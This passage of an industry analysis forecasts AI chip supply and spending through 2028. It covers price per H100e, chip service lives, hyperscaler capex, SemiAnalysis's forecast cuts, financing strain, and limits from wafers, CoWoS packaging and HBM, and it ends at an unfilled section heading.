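Investors and companies in the industry buy more detailed supply models, such as one from the research firm SemiAnalysis that estimates past and future production by company and by chip. A chip-by-chip model tracks the size and number of dies in each product, the manufacturing process, the amount and type of HBM, each designer's share of TSMC's packaging capacity, the selling price, and when volume production starts. Adding up the products gives a forecast for each company and quarter. The method relies on roadmaps, so it assumes that designers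 will launch their chips on time and at the promised speed.

The extra detail is most useful when one generation replaces another. In Dean's projection, a Rubin chip counts as about 6 H100e, while a B300 counts as about 2.5. If a delay led Nvidia to ship a million B300s in place of a million Rubins, the chip count would stay the same but the year's additions would fall by about 3.5 million H100e. A model that tracks only total packaging capacity could easily miss this drop.

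Commercial models can differ on basic facts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, SemiAnalysis put the price of a standard 72-GPU Blackwell rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, depending on the buyer, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million. The full models are available only to subscribers, so outsiders mostly see isolated figures like these and can't easily check why two models differ.

### Dividing spending by price

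A spending model rests on a simple division:

additions = spending on chips ÷ price per H100e

The price per H100e varies widely between chips. Each figure below is a chip's average price in Epoch AI's January 2026 table divided by its H100e rating.

| Chip | Price per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (Nvidia) | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| H100 (Nvidia) | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B300 (Nvidia) | $43,000 | $17,000 |
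| B200 (Nvidia) | $37,000 | $15,000 |
| MI355X (AMD) | $27,500 | $11,000 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| TPUv7 (Google) | $11,700 | $5,000 |

Most of the gap between Nvidia's and Google's chip prices is profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or roughly $2,500 per H100e, and Nvidia sells it for several times that. The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, so it includes Broadcom's profit but none for Google. This price will stop being a fair average as Google sells more TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its prices for those sales. The B300 costs more per H100e than the B200 because it has the same rated speed but about 100 gigabytes more memory, which isn't counted in H100e.

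The average price of an H100e, across all the chips in Epoch AI's table with a listed price, fell from about $23,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $13,000 in the third quarter of 2025, or about 31% a year. This rate may exaggerate the longer trend because the period includes the switch from Hopper to Blackwell. Epoch AI uses a slower rate, in which a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, equivalent to an annual price fall of about 23%.

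These inputs are enough for an estimate of additions in 2028:

1. Suppose AI capex is $1.5 trillion in 2028. This is a round number for illustration. In May 2026, Epoch expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during that year.
2. Suppose 40% of it, or $600 billion, pays for chips, and the rest pays for other server parts, networking, buildings and power equipment. For comparison, Dean estimated that AI servers took between 33% and 55% of capex at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta in 2024.
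3. Start from $14,000 per H100e, the average over the first three quarters of 2025, and let a dollar buy 30% more each year. After three years the price is $14,000 ÷ 1.3³, or about $6,400.
4. Divide: $600 billion ÷ $6,400 ≈ 94 million H100e.

Additions would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to rise from 13.5 million in 2025 to 94 million in 2028. At that rate, the extrapolation formula gives a stock of about 190 million H100e at the end of 2028.

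The assumed price of chips matters as much as the assumed total spending. At the prices in the table, $600 billion would buy 35 million H100e of B300s or almost 120 million H100e of TPUv7s, so a forecast must also assume which companies will sell the chips. Dean estimated that in 2024 Google spent $22 billion on AI servers and added about 1 million H100e, while Microsoft spent $32 billion and added 800,000.

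Spending can also push prices up. Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. When factories are at full output, extra money goes partly to the owners of the scarce capacity, so a forecast of chip numbers based on spending will be too high unless it accounts for this.

A forecast can also be too low. Hyperscaler capex grew about 70% in 2025. With each dollar buying 30% more computing power, additions should have grown about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch estimates that they grew 2.7-fold. Buyers may have shifted their budgets toward chips, and Blackwell cut the price per H100e sharply. For 2026, Epoch allowed for this uncertainty by translating 70% growth in spending into a range of 2-fold to 3-fold growth in computing capacity.

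The calculation is perhaps most useful in reverse, to test the extrapolations by how much spending they imply. At 2.5-fold growth, the world would add 211 million H100e in 2028. At $6,400 each, those chips would cost $1.35 trillion, and if chips were still 40% of AI capex, the total would be about $3.4 trillion. Epoch equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US GDP, so this would be around 10%. AI capex would have to reach nearly $8 trillion for 3.3-fold growth, but about $1.1 trillion for 1.7-fold growth.

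Much cheaper chips could make the 2.5-fold path affordable. To buy 211 million H100e for $600 billion, the price would have to drop to about $2,800 per H100e, close to what it costs to manufacture a B200 today. Newer designs will cost less to make per H100e, so such a price isn't impossible, but it would leave Nvidia and its suppliers with far thinner margins than they have now. Unless prices fall that far or spending is much higher than assumed here, a 2028 stock near 200 million H100e is more plausible than one near 350 million.

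### When old chips drop out

These forecasts all count chips that owners have switched off. This is safe only while sales grow quickly, because old chips are then a small share of the total. If sales have grown by a steady factor g each year for a long time, the total ever sold has grown by the same factor. The total four years ago was therefore 1/g⁴ of today's total, so that is the share of chips more than four years old. For an age of n years, the share is 1/gⁿ.

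| Yearly growth in sales | Older than 3 years | Older than 4 years | Older than 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.7× | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 1.3× | 46% | 35% | 21% |

With 1.3-fold growth, assuming that chips last three years instead of six reduces the estimated number in service by almost a third.

The assumed lifetime of chips has only a small effect on the forecast for 2028. Only about 6.5 million H100e in Epoch's database date from before 2025. If every chip failed after four years, the stock at the end of 2028 would be 2% smaller on the 2.5-fold path and 4% smaller on the 1.7-fold path. If every chip failed after three years, all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be gone, and the stock would be 6% and 14% smaller, respectively.

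Service life matters much more after growth stops. If annual sales level off, the stock keeps growing until retirements match sales, at which point it equals annual sales multiplied by service life. With sales of 100 million H100e a year, the stock would level off at 400 million if chips last four years and 600 million if they last six. If chip sales slowed around 2028, the stock would therefore keep growing for several more years.

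There is little direct evidence on how long AI chips last, partly because most of them are too new. Even the H100s that Nvidia sold in large numbers in 2023 will not be four years old until 2027. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan of three to six years is likely, but calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy".

Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations tend to provide less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. This happens even if every old chip keeps running, because the newer ones are faster and more numerous. The finding therefore doesn't show when owners switch old chips off.

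A working chip can be worth replacing if power is scarce. According to the power ratings in Epoch AI's table, an A100 needs about 1,270 watts per H100e, an H100 needs 700 and a B300 about 550. An owner who swaps A100s for B300s within a fixed power supply gets 2.3 times as much computing power. Swapping H100s for B300s adds only about 26%, so there is much less reason to replace an H100, which cost $25,000.

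When computing power is scarce, owners have good reason to keep old chips running. xAI opened its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in the summer of 2024. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1's oldest chips had by then been running for more than a year and a half. The deal does not show what those chips will be worth when they are four or six years old, especially if the shortage has ended by then.

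## How much will be spent on AI chips and data centers by 2028?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their plans in *Follow the CAPEX* and thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027. Forecasts for 2028 vary much more, partly because forecasters disagree about demand and partly because they count different things.

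### What goes into a spending forecast

The strongest evidence is the guidance companies give investors about their own spending plans. Hyperscalers usually give a number for the current year and only a description of the next. In October 2026, Google said that its capex would "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". Guidance for the current year can also change, as the four companies' plans for 2026 added up to about $640 billion in January and had risen by roughly $90 billion by October.

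Signed contracts cover spending further into the future. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four years of capex at its 2026 rate, though some of that will go on energy and inventory instead of capex. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that companies across the industry signed just under $1 trillion of binding data-center leases between January and mid-October. These contracts commit buyers to spending the money, but it is hard to say how much they will spend in any one year.

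Bank analysts turn this evidence into yearly forecasts. The average of these forecasts, called the consensus, can lag well behind events. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* put the August 2026 consensus for Nvidia's revenue in its next fiscal year at around $570 billion. Nvidia's own guidance that month implied almost $700 billion. Barclays had already argued that the consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2027 and 2028 was at least $225 billion too low, according to *Barclays' model shows AI spending cycle is far from peak*.

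A forecaster can also estimate what customers will pay for AI services, work out how much compute that revenue can support, and convert the compute into chip orders. SemiAnalysis uses this method alongside the supply-chain data in its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, which covers 22 chip vendors and more than 60 buyers. A revenue-based forecast can show spending falling in 2028 even while order books are still full in 2026.

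### Why the totals differ

The narrowest totals include only accelerators and equal the number sold times their average price. Capex is much broader. Google said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking, and the rest to data centers. Amazon's capex also covers its retail business. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent that quarter.

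Leases also complicate the totals. Meta owns 20% of two data-center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will rent the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029, so most of the construction cost will never be part of its capex. A total that includes leases covers more of the buildout, but it can count a building twice if it also includes the owner's construction costs.

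EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports an estimate for 2026 of nearly $800 billion from the data company FactSet, which is that high because it includes finance leases and customer prepayments. The Primer Desk, a website that compiles company filings, found that five large buyers, including Oracle, spent $586 billion on property and equipment over their latest four reported quarters. This total is lower, even though it covers an extra company, because it looks back over a year in which spending was rising fast.

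The 2028 consensus in the table below comes from *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), which attributes it to a November report by Bernstein.

| Total | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis forecast, November | 2026 | $392 billion | Accelerators from all vendors |
| Purchases compiled by The Primer Desk | Latest four quarters | $586 billion | Property and equipment, five buyers |
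| Company guidance | 2026 | $720–740 billion | Capex at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft |
| FactSet estimate, July | 2026 | Nearly $800 billion | Hyperscaler capex, finance leases and prepayments |
| Consensus cited by Bernstein | 2028 | About $1.6 trillion | Capex |

### Nvidia's forecast for 2027

On August 26, 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. She called this "a supply-constrained outlook" in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal 2028 begins at the end of January 2027, so the forecast covers roughly calendar 2027 and almost none of calendar 2028.

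Nvidia had never given a full-year forecast before, and CFO Dive reports that it called this one a "preliminary expectation". Kress said that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double, but that suppliers could not make enough parts, especially memory. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, estimated the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion in fiscal 2027, so 70% growth would bring in $699 billion and a doubling would bring in $822 billion, a difference of $123 billion.

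The unmet demand is weaker evidence than the 70%. When chips are scarce, buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need or to ask several suppliers for the same capacity, and they can easily revise a forecast they have shared with a supplier.

In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and expected $130 billion in the next quarter. If it meets that target, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to around $740 billion. Kress repeated the 75% forecast on December 1 and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

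### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast for 2028

On November 13, four days before Nvidia raised its outlook, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered the forecast of accelerator spending it had published eleven days earlier. The table shows the figures before and after the change. The new figures and the percentages come from 456X Semi-AI and from EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The old figures for 2028 and 2030 come from 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元*, and those for 2027 and 2029 are calculated from the size of the cuts.

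| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Cut | New growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Almost the same | $392 billion | About 0 | |
| 2027 | $774 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons and put more weight on the first two:

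1. **AI companies' revenue was growing more slowly.** The annualized revenue that the leading AI developers added in the third quarter of 2026 was smaller than in the second. SemiAnalysis reduced its forecast of new compute to an amount that it thought future revenue could pay for.
2. **Investors had become more cautious.** Lenders and shareholders were less willing to fund AI infrastructure, especially projects without a hyperscaler signed up as the customer. That slowed work on land, power and buildings, which left fewer places to install chips.
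3. **The US midterm elections delayed some data centers.** SemiAnalysis pushed back 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity that it had expected between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast even though it was still more optimistic about the AI developers' revenue than the average analyst. It did so because builders need outside funding, and funders decide whether to provide it based on their own expectations, so a project that would have paid for itself can go unbuilt.

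Nvidia accounts for most of the reduction. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Nvidia's compute revenue by 22% for 2027 and 39% for 2028, but left its forecast for Amazon's Trainium chips unchanged in both years. EconoTimes attributes part of the difference to Nvidia having more customers that are neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and often depend on borrowed money.

SemiAnalysis and Nvidia disagree about growth in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected spending on all accelerators to grow 60%, while Nvidia expected its own revenue to grow 75%. Nvidia is the better guide to a year that is about to start, because it can see its orders and its suppliers' plans. It has given no forecast for 2028.

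SemiAnalysis's $758 billion forecast is harder to compare with the $1.6 trillion consensus. If accelerators take 40% to 50% of capex, the consensus implies $640 billion to $800 billion of accelerator spending, a range that includes SemiAnalysis's figure. But if the consensus covers only hyperscalers, spending by neoclouds and other buyers would raise the total, and SemiAnalysis's forecast would be well below the accelerator spending that total implies. The old forecast of $1.04 trillion would have been 65% of the consensus total.

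### A second cut in December

SemiAnalysis soon lowered its 2028 forecast again, from $758 billion to $590 billion, according to *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026), an article published on December 9 by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In total, the forecast fell by 43% in a little over five weeks.

SemiAnalysis now expects spending on accelerators to fall in 2028, but the size of the drop is unclear. The article puts the new 2028 figure 19% below SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027, which it gives as $726 billion. In November, the 2027 forecast was $627 billion. SemiAnalysis may have raised it after Nvidia's results, or the article may have swapped two digits. If the 2027 forecast is still $627 billion, the drop would be 6%.

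The second cut was mostly a cut in volume. SemiAnalysis lowered the AI computing capacity that it expected companies outside China to install in 2028 from 50.5 gigawatts to 38. Spending per gigawatt hardly changed:

- November: $758 billion ÷ 50.5 gigawatts ≈ $15.0 billion per gigawatt
- December: $590 billion ÷ 38 gigawatts ≈ $15.5 billion per gigawatt

OpenAI accounts for almost half of the reduction, at 6 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis also cut 2 gigawatts from Meta's demand, about 1 from Google's own demand, and 3.5 from the demand of neoclouds and other buyers. It left Anthropic's demand unchanged because the company's finances looked stronger after its stock market listing, and because its profits from inference could help fund research.

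Because the forecast depends so heavily on one customer, it can also rise again quickly. SemiAnalysis said that a much stronger model from OpenAI could reverse its cuts, but that it might cut its 2029 and 2030 forecasts again without faster revenue growth.

### How much computing power the money would buy

Dollars are a poor guide to computing power when prices are falling. In the November forecast, spending on accelerators grows by 21% in 2028, but the area of silicon in those accelerators grows by 80%. Each square millimeter would therefore bring in about a third less money:

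1.21 ÷ 1.80 ≈ 0.67

SemiAnalysis expects HBM to get cheaper and Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. It cut its forecast of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue from 2026 to 2030 by 11%, without changing the number of chips, because cheaper HBM would lower the chips' prices.

456X Semi-AI concludes that falling prices, more than falling volumes, explain the November cuts. That fits the 2030 forecast, in which SemiAnalysis cut spending by 40% but chip area by only 15%. It fits 2028 less well, because the forecast of HBM needed that year fell by 30%, slightly more than spending did. A large part of the 2028 cut therefore reflects a forecast of less hardware.

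Chips also get faster for their size. If computing power per unit of area keeps growing 1.35-fold a year, the historical rate that Dean used, an 80% increase in area means:

1.80 × 1.35 ≈ 2.4 times as much computing power added in 2028 as in 2027

That is close to the growth rate of recent years, though most headlines presented the forecast as a slump. The true multiple could be lower, because SemiAnalysis's measure of area includes parts of the chip that do no arithmetic. SemiAnalysis also expects the power draw of future chips to rise more slowly than before, which may limit their speed.

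These forecasts can be converted into H100e using the price trend from the previous section ($14,000 per H100e in 2025, with each dollar buying 30% more every year). Spending of $392 billion in 2026 and $627 billion in 2027 would add about 36 million and 76 million H100e. Including the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, the total would reach 132 million by the end of 2027. The table shows four scenarios for how much 2028 could add. The last row assumes that chip area is 25% below the November forecast, in line with the cut in gigawatts.

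| 2028 forecast | Assumption about prices | Price per H100e | Additions in 2028 (H100e) | Stock at end of 2028 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November, $758 billion | Steady trend | $6,400 | 119 million | 251 million |
| November, $758 billion | From chip area | $4,100 | 184 million | 316 million |
| December, $590 billion | Steady trend | $6,400 | 93 million | 225 million |
| December, $590 billion | From chip area | $4,300 | 138 million | 270 million |

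The assumption about prices affects the totals more than the difference between the two spending forecasts does. All four totals are higher than the 190 million H100e from the spending example in the previous section, mainly because SemiAnalysis expects so much spending in 2026 and 2027. Chips bought in those two years would make up a third to a half of the stock by the end of 2028, so even if spending fell sharply in 2028, the world would have far more computing power than it has now.

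### Can the buyers pay?

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, combined capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the group as a whole would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

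The third-quarter results fit that projection. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) of $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The twelve-month total had been $151 billion three months before. It fell by $88 billion because the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025. Free cash flow averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so the four companies probably spent around $36 billion more than they took in during the latest quarter.

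Amazon's free cash flow changed the most. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that it fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive.

Rich companies can keep building even with negative cash flow. In the last week of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares, according to *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026). But the cost is rising. That week, the credit rating agency S&P Global kept Meta's high rating but lowered its outlook to negative. It expected Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028, with negative free cash flow in all three years. According to 金融界, SemiAnalysis thinks Meta may now be planning to cut its 2028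 capex by nearly 40%.

The companies that develop AI models are less financially secure. In October, OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its expected valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. SemiAnalysis warned in December that OpenAI could struggle to pay its debts by 2028 if its business did not improve. OpenAI might then stop buying compute and start selling it, which would lower chip rental prices and make new data centers less attractive to everyone else.

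Anthropic has been in a better position. Its filing for a stock market listing showed positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI compute. The case study was published before investors sold off technology shares in October. It also covered one of the developers best able to raise money, so it is weak evidence about financing for a neocloud with no hyperscaler as a customer.

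Suppliers have begun to fill some of the gap. Broadcom can guarantee its customers' borrowing for land, power, buildings and computer systems, according to EconoTimes. A guarantee lets a customer borrow more cheaply, or borrow when it otherwise couldn't, and the supplier sells more chips. Martin describes how Nvidia also uses its financial strength to turn demand into sales, including sales to AI developers.

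These arrangements make spending in 2027 more likely, but they also make a sharp fall afterward more damaging. If a customer can't repay a loan that Broadcom has guaranteed, Broadcom owes the lender money, probably when its chip sales are falling too. The arrangements also make order books weaker evidence of future spending, because some of the demand exists only while the seller helps pay for it.

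### Will AI revenue be enough?

SemiAnalysis was worried that the leading AI developers' annualized revenue, which is their current rate of sales projected over a full year, was rising by less each quarter. It estimated that this revenue rose by $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third, and expected it to rise by $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth.

A smaller increase in revenue matters because developers' existing revenue already has to pay for the chips they have, so they need new revenue to buy more. If annualized revenue rises by the same amount every quarter, developers can keep buying chips at a steady rate. For purchases to keep growing, the increases have to grow too, unless developers had been underspending or investors cover the difference.

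Google expects its servers to last about six years. As a rough calculation, spreading the $627 billion of accelerators in SemiAnalysis's November forecast for 2027 over that time gives a cost of about $105 billion a year, before electricity, buildings, staff or interest. At the pace expected for the fourth quarter of 2026, AI developers would add $80 billion to $100 billion of annualized revenue in a year, which is less than the yearly cost of the chips alone.

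AI developers don't have to pay for all of those chips, since hyperscalers also use them for advertising, search and other cloud customers. The evidence on demand from these other uses is more encouraging. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

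Cloud revenue is not entirely separate evidence, because AI developers are among the biggest cloud customers. When a developer spends investors' money on computing, a hyperscaler records the payment as revenue. This revenue growth lasts only if the developer's own customers eventually pay enough to cover its computing costs.

Optimists also expect lower costs to increase demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argued in October that more data centers would make AI cheaper and better, and would probably speed up revenue growth for the companies that sell it. Meta made a similar argument about its AI agent, Muse, which is expensive to run. The company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to profit from it once enough people use it.

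The December revision challenges that argument. SemiAnalysis found that customers were using more AI, measured in tokens, but that falling prices were slowing revenue growth. It also thought that the market for AI coding tools was becoming saturated and that better models no longer reliably increased revenue. If the price per token falls by half, usage has to more than double to bring in extra revenue that could help pay for data centers.

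One or two weak quarters can't settle the question, because shortages of compute may have held back sales and a single popular product could raise revenue quickly. But hyperscalers and developers have to decide on much of their 2028 spending during 2027, before they know how the extra capacity arriving that year will affect revenue. Guidance, contracts and full order books strongly support a forecast of about $1 trillion in spending by the four hyperscalers in 2027. The $1.6 trillion consensus for 2028 depends on revenue growth picking up again. On the latest evidence, $590 billion to $760 billion is a more reasonable range for accelerator spending in 2028 than the $1.04 trillion that SemiAnalysis expected at the start of November.

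## Can enough chips be manufactured?

Chip factories can probably produce enough for the amount of computing power added each year to roughly double annually through 2028. Continuing the 2.5-fold growth of recent years would require more packaging capacity than TSMC is reported to be planning, and probably more memory and wafers too. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth assumes that parts will be in short supply. In October 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's unfilled orders were still rising even though it kept increasing supply, according to 金融界's *英伟达黄仁勋称AI芯片需求持续超过供应能力* (2026).

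### The scarcest part sets the total

The scarcest input limits chip output, so when one shortage eases, another input becomes the limit. The example below uses made-up numbers, in millions of chips. Each year, packaging capacity doubles, HBM supply grows by half and die production grows by a quarter.

| Enough for | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | **10** | 20 | 40 |
| HBM | 12 | **18** | 27 |
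| Dies | 16 | 20 | **25** |
| Chips produced | 10 | 18 | 25 |

In year 2, packaging doubles but output rises only 80%, because there is only enough HBM for 18 million chips. In year 3, dies are the limit, and output grows only 39%. A forecaster who saw the packaging shortage in year 1 and extrapolated from packaging plans would expect 40 million chips in year 3, 60% more than can be made.

New designs can also change which part is scarce. If each year-2 chip carried a third more memory, the same HBM supply would be enough for only 13.5 million chips. Nvidia's switch from the B200 to the B300, which carries more memory, had a similar effect.

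### Lithography and leading-edge wafers

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. ASML sold just under 50 in 2025, but it had prepared for far higher sales. In 2022 it told investors that it planned to be able to build 90 a year by 2025 or 2026. A new machine typically arrives a year or more after it is ordered.

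ASML's lithography machines last for many years, and chipmakers can switch them from making phone processors to making AI chips. ASML's output therefore limits how fast total wafer capacity can grow, but AI chip production can grow faster than total capacity for a while. Lithography is unlikely to be the tightest limit on AI chip production before 2029.

Wafer factories are a more serious concern. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned $52 billion to $56 billion of capital spending for 2026. Wei expected this spending to add almost no supply that year and a little in 2027, with most of the new supply coming in 2028 and 2029. Decisions made before 2026 therefore largely fixed the wafer supply for 2027.

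That supply is already tight. Citing supply-chain sources, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced processes, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, were both short of capacity in September 2026. Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations, and Amazon's chip division had recently gained more 3-nanometer capacity. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, wafers become the limit only after 2027. The 2026 shortage suggests that there is less slack than Dean assumed, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because a chip designer that lacks memory or packaging can't use extra wafers anyway.

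### Advanced packaging

The usual measure of packaging capacity is the number of wafers that TSMC's CoWoS lines can process each month. These wafers hold interposers, thin layers whose wiring connects the processor to its HBM. The figures below for 2024 to 2027 come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays a report by the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

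| Year | CoWoS wafers per month, by year-end | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Just over 30,000 | |
| 2025 | 70,000 | About 2× |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | 200,000–260,000 | 1.5–2× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1–1.3× |

These figures come from supply-chain reports, not company guidance, and analysts' estimates vary. In the summer, Mizuho Securities raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 wafers a month to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). TSMC has also beaten its earlier plans. It originally aimed for 110,000 by the end of 2026.

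Packaging capacity can be expanded faster than wafer production. Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC has had crews building new plants around the clock. But *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC had still not divided its equipment orders among suppliers. Machines ordered that month would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest, so each further month of delay would have reduced what the new lines could produce in 2027.

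The capacity figures allow a rough forecast of computing power. Average capacity over a year is about halfway between the figures for the start and the end of that year. On the lower path, with 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, the averages are 100,000 in 2026, 165,000 in 2027 and 230,000 in 2028. Suppose that the chip area TSMC can package grows in line with its wafer capacity, and that computing power per unit of area keeps growing 1.35-fold a year:

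- 2027: 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times the additions of 2026
- 2028: 1.39 × 1.35 ≈ 1.9 times the additions of 2027

If the world adds 30 million H100e in 2026, in line with recent growth, it would then add about 67 million in 2027 and 125 million in 2028, bringing the stock to about 240 million at the end of 2028. If TSMC instead reaches 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and stays at that level, the stock would reach about 270 million. Both totals are below the roughly 310 million that 2.5-fold growth in each of 2027 and 2028 would give from the same starting point.

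Bigger packages could lower these totals. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for at most 23 packages of 3,000 square millimeters or 15 of 4,500. If a company doubled its wafers while its packages grew that much, it would get only 30% more packages. Dean divided each year's growth by 1.2 to allow for harder packaging. The same adjustment on the lower path would give a stock of about 190 million.

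Some CoWoS capacity will also go to chips that aren't AI accelerators, such as the ordinary processors that AI agents need to run their tools. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's processors to take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's chips a smaller one. However, packaging companies such as Amkor are adding their own lines, and Intel offers a rival technology called EMIB. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that Wei, when asked about EMIB in July, said CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight".

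### High-bandwidth memory and the 2026 shortage

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from DRAM, the same kind of memory chip that goes into phones and PCs. They stack the chips and run thousands of vertical connections through each stack. Micron has said that HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity. At that ratio, when a memory maker moves a wafer to HBM, phone and PC makers lose about three gigabytes for every gigabyte that AI chips gain.

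This has caused a severe memory shortage. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) covers a December forecast by the market researcher IDC, which found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. It expects phone and PC shipments to each fall about 14% that year and to fall again in 2027. Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

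Memory makers' revenue has risen sharply. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the quarter ending around the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026). That is about 4.5 times the $13.6 billion of a year earlier. No company can add memory factories fast enough to explain that increase, so most of it must come from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products.

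High prices encourage memory makers to expand, but new factories will open too late to add much supply in 2027. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new plant in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and factories take many more months to reach full output. Samsung plans to open another large plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2028. HBM also needs its own stacking and testing lines, and each new version has to pass the chip designer's tests before the maker can sell it in volume.

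The faster way to get more HBM is to take capacity from other products. If the committed half of memory capacity all serves AI, raising that share to three-quarters would increase AI's memory supply by 50% without new factories. It would also halve the supply for everyone else, while phone and PC makers are already cutting production. AI buyers can probably afford to outbid them, but each further shift will cost more.

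To secure its supply, Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix in June 2026 to develop and provide memory for its future chips (NVIDIA, 2026). Samsung and Micron also supply HBM4, the latest version, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to TrendForce. Having three suppliers protects Nvidia if one has trouble, but it doesn't help much when none of them has spare capacity.

### Substrates and testing

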